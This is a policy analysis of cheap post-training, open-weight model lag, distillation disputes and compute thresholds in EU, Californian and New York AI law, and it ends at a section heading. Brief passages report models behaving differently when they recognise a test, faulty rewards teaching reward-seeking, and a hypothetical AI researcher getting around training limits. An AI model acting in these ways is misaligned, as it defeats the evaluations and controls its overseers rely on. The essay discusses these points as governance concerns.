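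Even so, the savings Epoch AI described for GPT-5 didn't shrink the research budget, because OpenAI could use the compute it saved to go further. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Dylan Patel expects the leading laboratories to keep moving compute from inference to training. Cheaper gains raised the amount a laboratory has to spend to stay in front, even though they lowered the price of reaching a given level of ability.

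## Which developers have come close to the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic now spend heavily on post-training, but companies with much smaller budgets sell models that come close to theirs on some tests. Some of these companies save money by starting from a model that another firm has published, and others by training on the outputs of a stronger model. Coming close to the frontier can mean matching the best model of a year ago, matching today's best model in one kind of work, or leading overall.

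### Products built on another firm's model

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026. TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026) describes how a developer found the name of the underlying model, Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's settings. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed the news and said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

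According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 partly because it predicted Cursor's own code well. Cursor continued pretraining the model on text that was mostly code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of the software its customers use. The table shows the results, in per cent.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
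|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor wrote from its own engineers' work. Gains on the public tests are smaller and depend on who ran the tests. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would make Composer 2 less than a point better than Kimi K2.5, its base model. OpenAI reported 75.1 for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, which would put GPT-5.4 13 points ahead of Composer 2 instead of 5.

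Composer 2 also took a lot of compute, even though Cursor built it on another developer's model, Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the compute came from the Kimi base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, but on either reading Cursor supplied most of the compute. If the quarter refers to all compute, Cursor used three times as much as the base had taken. By comparison, DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 added about 5 per cent to the GPU-hours used to train V3.

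Cursor went further in May with Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi K2.5. Cursor reports in *Composer* that it contributed 85 per cent of the total compute, or 5.7 times as much as went into the base model. If Kimi K2.5 cost as much to train as DeepSeek-V3's final run, about $5.6 million, and Cursor paid the same price for compute, Cursor's share would have cost about $17 million for Composer 2 and $32 million for Composer 2.5.

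Extra training improved Cursor's Composer model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and scored 63.2 per cent on a harder version of CursorBench, compared with 52.2 per cent for Composer 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8 per cent at its highest setting. In Cursor's July results, the average task cost $0.55 with Composer 2.5 and $11.02 with Opus. By then Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 72.9 per cent, at $18.02 a task.

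Composer 2.5 did less well in tests by Cognition, a rival of Cursor that makes the programming agent Devin. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Composer 2.5 scored 25.6 per cent on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, compared with 38.5 per cent for Opus 4.7. It also reports a score of 71.6 per cent for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Cursor had reported 79.8. Composer 2.5 therefore matched the frontier on Cursor's programming benchmark but was well behind it on Cognition's.

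Cognition also builds on Kimi models. It made SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7 in July and SWE-2 from Kimi K3 in September. The table shows percentages. The figures for Kimi K2.7 come from Pan and colleagues, and those for the other models come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
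| DeepSWE 1.1 | – | 37.7 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | 7.6 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

Cognition's SWE-2 is close to the best models on three of the four tests and ahead of them on one of those three. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench 4, it scores less than half as much as Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer who looked only at the other three would wrongly think that Cognition had caught up.

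Pan and colleagues argue that SWE-1.7 challenges the idea of a "post-training ceiling", because it gained 12 points on FrontierCode over a Kimi model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. That gain is good evidence that Moonshot's training had left room for improvement. But Kimi K3 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on all four tests before Cognition did any work on it. The move from the earlier Kimi model to K3 added 14 points on FrontierCode, some of them from Moonshot's own post-training, and Cognition's training then added about 6. A company that builds on Kimi models has to repeat its work every few months, and its results depend heavily on what Moonshot publishes.

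Companies outside programming have begun to do the same. Harvey, which sells software to law firms, trained its first model from Kimi K3 and announced it in August 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI的“亲儿子”，想要用中国开源模型拿回自主权*.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Moonshot pretrains its own models, probably with much less compute than the leaders have. In an August interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the same interview, less than 10 per cent is going to the whole of China.

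In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as well on an index of many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

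Earlier open-weight models had similar lags at release, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

This method can make a lag look too short. Suppose the best proprietary model scores 300 in January and a new one scores 340 in June. An open-weight model that scores 301 in August counts as two months behind, although it is barely better than January's leader. Something similar may have happened with Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, so Raschka's method pairs the two. But SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

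Other measurements mostly give longer lags. On Epoch AI's capability index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, which is 0.8 of a doubling. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was about 4.4 months (0.8 × 5.5).

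The lag also varies by subject and test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because developers can tune their models for a public benchmark, deliberately or not.

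Even a delay of ten months would mean that the best open-weight models have passed the frontier of a year ago. Their developers have also spent less than the delay alone would explain. If a leader's compute spending grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's does by one estimate, then four months ago it was spending 63 per cent of what it spends now, and ten months ago about 31 per cent. A laboratory that repeated the leader's work four months later would therefore save only about a third. Laboratories that spend much less than that must be saving in other ways, such as skipping experiments that others have already tried, serving fewer customers or training on a stronger model's answers.

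### The dispute over distillation

The amount Chinese laboratories have saved by learning from American models has become a diplomatic issue. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

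In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told the agency that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

Published research makes both views plausible but doesn't settle the question. Distillation from R1 worked very well on a strong Qwen base model, but the 2023 imitation study found that training weaker base models on ChatGPT's answers did little to improve their abilities. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have needed a strong base model before distillation could take it near the frontier, and pretraining one also requires skill and compute.

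The lags don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Lags would be longer on private benchmarks if developers had copied answers to familiar kinds of question, but also if they had tuned their models for public benchmarks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about two months after Fable 5.1 came out, which would have left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result. If Moonshot trained on other models' answers at all, it could have used earlier models instead.

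Catching up to the frontier costs less than reaching it first, whether or not the official is right. If the official is right, American laboratories bore some of the cost of Composer and SWE-2, because those products start from Moonshot's models, and followers depend on the leaders continuing to release better models.

### Start-ups that pretrain their own models

A company that builds on someone else's model risks losing access to it. Cursor faced this risk even before it used Moonshot's Kimi, because it sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while competing with their programming tools. The Decoder notes that this left Cursor little room to set its own prices. Building Composer made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI but made it dependent on Moonshot.

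Cursor, the best-known company to approach the frontier by post-training an open-weight model, decided that it needed its own base model and got the computing power by joining a much larger company. When it released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, according to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026), which also reports that the new model has more than 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on over 100,000 GPUs. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that by July the two companies were preparing to release their first joint model as a competitor to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Cursor took the name Grok Build in November, according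 to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Pretraining may not have to be so expensive. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a start-up that builds programming models, reports that its base model predicts text as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model after training with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and produced a model that beat every open-weight base model Magic tested. Magic estimates that training such a model with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

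Magic measured the loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. It tested on private code, recent research papers with few citations, and solutions to unpublished mathematics problems, after removing anything that closely matched its training data. The size of the saving depends on the text. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 48-fold on code and 127-fold on the mathematics solutions, but only 21-fold on mathematics papers. Kimi K3 wrote the solutions, so a model trained on similar machine-written text would predict them more easily.

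Ratios like these are also sensitive to small errors in the loss. On code, Magic's loss was 0.222 after 10^22 FLOP, 0.202 after 10^23 and 0.194 after 10^24. At the rate between the last two points, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.008, so an error of 0.004 would change the estimated saving about threefold. Magic's headline claim of a more than tenfold saving would still hold on code with an error of that size.

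The saving would also be smaller against newer models than against DeepSeek. Magic cites evidence that Kimi K3's pretraining was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Magic's saving over K2 on code is 31-fold, so its saving over K3 would be roughly 12-fold. Magic couldn't test the base models behind Claude or GPT, which may be as efficient as its own.

Half a million dollars also covers only the training run. Magic reached its recipe through tens of changes, after repeatedly failing to train larger models, and it gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport. Despite its low loss, the model would still need post-training to become a finished product, and past OpenAI models with almost equal losses differed by more than 20 points on a capability index. But if other developers can reproduce the result, a small company could have a good base model without waiting for Moonshot to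 publish one, and post-training would be the larger expense.

### Does cheap post-training spread ability or concentrate it?

The record so far gives some support to the idea that cheap post-training lets anyone with a good base model reproduce frontier behaviour. Nine days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Cognition came within a point of it on FrontierCode, using a model that Moonshot had published. This matches the current frontier in only part of one field, but that may be all that customers need from a company that sells only programming tools.

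Lambert argues in the November talk that complete post-training at the frontier is getting out of reach for lack of resources. Complete post-training covers far more than the programming that Cursor and Cognition trained for. OpenAI and Anthropic also train for research, office work, conversation and much else, and each needs its own tasks and graders. SWE-2's poor result on Terminal-Bench 4 suggests that a narrower effort leaves gaps even within programming. Lambert adds that the problem is solvable with a lot of funding and commitment. Moonshot, for example, trained a separate specialist for each combination of subject and reasoning effort before merging them into Kimi K3. Complete post-training is therefore possible outside the two leading companies, but not on a university group's budget.

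Dylan Patel argues that AI development will concentrate in the companies that can pay the most for chips. A megawatt of computing costs about $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that earns that much can outbid others for the next megawatt, use it to train a better model and earn still more. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI compute within a few years. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, writes that the two of them found no clear counterforce to this centralization.

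Open-weight models could weaken Anthropic's ability to outbid rivals by forcing it to cut prices. Mozilla lists an open model that costs 30 per cent as much as Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a general index. If Anthropic had to cut all its prices to that level and sold no more than before, its revenue would fall from $50 million to $15 million a megawatt, leaving almost nothing for outbidding anyone. That hasn't happened, which suggests that many customers see a difference the index doesn't capture, or that they will pay a large premium for a model that is a few months ahead. The premium will be hardest to defend on routine work. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation, and treats their long-term future as a question of economics more than of ability.

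The same essay suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users. This would favor companies with many customers, not necessarily those with the most chips. Cursor, for example, built Composer on a base model it hadn't made, trained it on users' reactions, and released improved versions several times a day.

None of these developers leads overall, and building on other companies' models is a poor way to take the lead. A company that starts from published weights begins months behind, and one that trains on a stronger model's answers needs that model to exist already. Companies that only post-train also need someone to keep paying for new base models and releasing them for free. Mozilla notes that Washington recently debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against it. If Moonshot had stopped publishing after Kimi K2.7, Cognition would have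 started SWE-2 from a model that scored 30 per cent on FrontierCode instead of 44 per cent.

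## Compute thresholds in law, and the alternatives proposed

DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model with about 5 per cent more computing time. Cognition came within a point of Fable 5.1 on one programming test by training a model that Moonshot had published. Yet the strictest AI rules in the European Union, California and New York depend on compute thresholds.

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the two American thresholds are 10^26. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in training, as in the earlier example of reinforcement learning costs, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million.

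### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act puts basic duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of a model "with systemic risk" must also evaluate it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to show that a model above the threshold doesn't match the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

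According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, legislators amended the Act in 2026 and parts of it already apply, but it will not take full effect until 2028. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

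The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a provider should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, compute spent on failed attempts in reinforcement learning should count too.

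California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

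| Compute used for | EU (10^25) | California (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
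| Evaluations and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold, as 机器之心 notes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that largely aligned it with California's law, including the revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

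The 10^26 threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order that required developers to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

The EU's exclusion of teacher models matters more than it did in 2025, because many laboratories now train several specialist models and distil them into one. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains twelve specialists from it with 5 × 10^23 each, and uses 2 × 10^23 to distil them into a student. All the training together uses 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP. If the specialists count as teachers, the student's total is 6.2 × 10^24, and the presumption doesn't apply.

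If the developer had instead combined the specialists by averaging their parameters, the guidelines would count the compute used to train them, and the model would be over the threshold. A developer could reasonably rely on the Commission's list of exclusions, which explicitly names the training of parent models, though the Commission could argue that its general rule covers everything that made the student capable.

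### Tuning someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider under the guidelines only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the law firm Freshfields explains, it should use a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

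| Model | Added training, as a share of the original compute | More than one third? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | 1.8% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3%, in GPU-hours | No |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Yes |

The one-third rule wouldn't have applied to OpenAI and DeepSeek because they tuned their own models. An original provider adds its post-training compute to the model's total. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and R1's training brings that to at most about 3.5 × 10^24, roughly a third of the EU threshold. The first two rows show what an outside company could do. Such a company could have repeated R1's training on V3 six times without becoming a provider.

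By contrast, Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 could both exceed the EU threshold for systemic risk, although Cursor never pretrained a model from scratch, because the guidelines generally count the training behind inherited parameters. If Kimi K2.5 took as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, Composer 2 used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total and Composer 2.5 about 2.2 × 10^25. These estimates and the table are based on the assumption that Cursor's statements about Composer refer to all the training compute.

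The rule therefore applies only to modifications that use a lot of compute, regardless of how much they change the model. R1's training used far less compute relative to that of its base model, V3, than Composer 2's did relative to its own, but R1 scored roughly twice as high as V3 on AIME 2024.

The allowance also grows with the compute used to train the base model. A third of V3's GPU-hours would cost about $1.9 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. A company could spend around $58 million modifying a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the rule applied. A stronger base usually gains more from the same post-training, so the most capable models could undergo the largest unregulated changes.

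### Frontier models below the American threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

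Anthropic didn't say which models were above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable and Mythos were, and probably Opus 5.5. For the earlier Opus 4 models, Nesov's revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which makes 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider's guess can be badly wrong. Nesov had previously put these models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

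A Claude model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above the EU threshold, so Anthropic would have to meet the full set of duties for it. In California the same model wouldn't count as a frontier model, so Anthropic could release it without the report that SB 53 requires. SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if it had trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, Anthropic would then have to publish a framework for its frontier models, but the framework wouldn't have to cover the smaller model.

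The gap could widen. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 would then place no frontier duties on that developer, whatever its revenue. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP. That would bring a model of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP back within the threshold, but not DeepSeek-V3.

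backslashN argues that the disclosure is also bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. At the training speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP and 29 days to perform 10^25.

Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and recent methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10^26 FLOP. A project that large would be hard to hide, though each further improvement in efficiency would make hiding it easier.

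### The case for a crude filter

The best-known defence of thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that compute is cheap to measure, that developers can estimate it before training and that outsiders can check it. It also rises with both a model's capability and its developer's resources. Heim and Koessler say regulators should use compute only to choose which models to examine, then use other evidence to decide what to require.

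Under the EU rules, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. Tests of the finished model cannot give that much warning. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but values a single number that providers can calculate easily. It allows an error of 30 per cent in their estimates.

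Thresholds also exempt people who use or lightly adapt a model. Caputo considers this an advantage of rules written for large pretraining runs, since the few companies that could afford such runs could also afford to comply.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that fixed compute thresholds go out of date because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, as smaller models often overtake larger ones and many improvements add little to training compute. Hooker recommends thresholds that move over time and form part of a broader measure of risk.

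Caputo expected pretraining to reach a practical limit and progress to shift to reasoning. The Act refers to compute used for training, a phrase that would have to be stretched to cover reasoning. Five months later, the Commission answered part of this objection by counting fine-tuning and private synthetic data. The prediction about pretraining looks wrong, since Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026. Thresholds still became less reliable, partly because developers learned to pretrain better models with less compute.

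Caputo's practical worry has held up better. Although the Commission can in theory designate any sufficiently capable model, it has limited staff and uses the threshold to get a short list of companies to watch. If a dozen firms can approach the frontier by tuning published models, a regulator that relies on the list will miss some of them. Wrongly including a weak model mostly creates some work for its provider, who can contest the classification, but a strong model that is wrongly left out will be caught only if someone at the Commission notices it.

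### Which fault to repair

Cheap post-training, better pretraining and longer answers all weaken the link between training compute and capability, but a legal change that addresses one may not address the others.

The EU and California already count post-training compute, but this makes little difference when post-training uses little compute. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 per cent for reasoning training, the total is still below the 10^25 threshold, even if the gain in mathematics matches that from a tenfold increase in pretraining. If post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, the total is 1.8 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to use a lot of compute for post-training, so the developers most likely to stay below the threshold this way are followers that tune or distil from an existing model. Covering them requires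 tests of the finished model, or a rule for modifiers that depends on how much the model improved.

Thresholds should fall as pretraining becomes more efficient. Magic reported matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. With that reduction, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and the guidelines mention better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

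If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall tenfold about every two years to keep covering models with that ability. Repeated cuts would eventually make it useless as a filter, because many companies and some universities could afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.7 million at the prices used above.

Inference compute falls outside every threshold because users run models after training ends. At the costs assumed earlier for a model with 100 billion active parameters, one attempt of a million tokens costs about $2.80. A thousand attempts at a dangerous task would cost about $2,800 and use about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of 10^25. Lowering the training threshold wouldn't address this. Regulators would need to test models with as much inference compute as a determined user could buy, or impose legal obligations on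 the companies that sell the compute.

The main fault of the American threshold in 2026 seems to be that developers get more from each FLOP of training. Anthropic's models are under 10^26 FLOP even with reinforcement learning counted. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes the growth in capabilities mainly to algorithmic progress. That includes better methods in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic hasn't published how much each contributed. Kaplan adds that a laboratory still needs enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold for single models misses much of that compute.

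### Testing finished models

A capability test measures what legislators care about, regardless of which stage of training produced the ability. A threshold of 140 on Anthropic's capability index would cover o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not GPT-4.5. A limit on pretraining could easily cover GPT-4.5 but not the other three.

Tests can still miss gains from post-training done afterward. A company might test an open-weight model in March, and someone else might train it to reason about virology in June. Testers can partly allow for this by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task before they score it. R1's training runs cost $294,000, so spending a similar amount on this fine-tuning would show roughly what a small team could add.

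A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. 机器之心 reported that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being evaluated among four recent Claude models. Low scores for dangerous behaviour are therefore harder to trust in the models where they matter most.

Timing is another weakness, because a developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to test unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of several days before a new model is used for AI research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, including embedded evaluators and outside auditing.

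Regulators would still have to decide which models to test. The EU treats models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as probably general-purpose, and a training run of that size costs about $170,000. Testing every model above that threshold as thoroughly as the most capable models need would be very expensive, so regulators would first need a cheap way to screen them. Public benchmark scores could help, since developers publish them anyway and a sudden rise after fine-tuning would be visible.

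### Rules for companies

A law could apply to large AI companies and cover everything they develop. California's strictest duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute threshold and the revenue test, so the revenue test narrows the law rather than extending it to large companies below the compute threshold. If meeting either test were enough, Anthropic would be covered by its revenue alone, even if every Claude model used less than 10^26 FLOP.

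A rule based on research spending would count the teacher models, failed experiments and training tasks that the EU's compute count leaves out. It would also cover a well-funded laboratory that had no product and therefore no revenue. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, so a threshold of, say, $1 billion a year would cover it however it divided the money between pretraining and post-training.

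A high spending threshold would miss gains made by small companies, and cheap post-training makes such gains more common. DeepSeek's research computing for R1 and Magic's larger training run probably cost no more than a few million dollars each. A threshold low enough to catch projects of that size would also cover a great many ordinary software companies.

Company rules are therefore best suited to risks from frontier development, such as what a laboratory does with unreleased models. They do little about abilities that have already spread. They also have to distinguish between a company's products, since a laboratory with a dangerous model may also sell small ones that need no special treatment.

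### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses partly to propose a limit based on them. Developers would agree on a level of loss, along with other measurements, and commit not to train models below that loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone for lifting the limit is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

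*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's expectation that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the slower average rate between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.066 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about six months and 0.68 in about nine and a half. At either rate, developers would have little time to negotiate a limit in that range.

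One clear advantage of a loss threshold over a compute threshold is that it accounts for better algorithms. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a better measure for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A loss limit would catch a model like Magic's, however little compute its training took.

Such a limit would not catch gains from post-training, which Kaplan gives as one of three drawbacks. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

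Kaplan's second objection, according to 机器之心, is that developers could raise their models' measured loss with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't choose models by their loss. For example, developers could test a model on text formatted differently from its training text. But to get a lower score on a capability index, a laboratory would have to make a worse product or lie about what it can do.

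Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. An auditor would easily notice this, but subtler versions would be harder to find. They also ask what should count as gaming when a company changes its training objective or tokenizer for ordinary reasons.

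Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which would make Claude models look closer to a common limit than they are. Measuring loss per byte, as Magic did, would correct for this. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a related concern that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

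Kaplan argues that the shift would be dangerous as well as unhelpful. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a faulty reward in even one can teach a model to pursue scores in unintended ways. Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through post-training together. Those with stronger pretraining did better on an automated audit, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

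That is weak evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning. The four models differed mainly in their base, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a developer applies much more reinforcement learning to the same base. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, and may have behaved better for that reason. Evidence also supports OpenAI's opposing concern, since models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

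The incentive to switch to reinforcement learning is easier to accept. In the simple budget model, a developer that can't spend more on pretraining will put the next dollar into post-training even at a poor return. The chess experiments suggest that those returns would diminish without a better base model, so the limit would probably slow progress without stopping it. Larsen and colleagues, however, think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, and that this system could then find ways around the limit.

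They still support the proposal because slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none, and developers could add limits on post-training later. They would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, because otherwise unused improvements would accumulate while the limit was in force. A company that later broke the agreement could then use them to catch up very quickly, perhaps to near where it would have been without the limit, and stolen methods could speed up other developers.

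### Auditing how companies use compute

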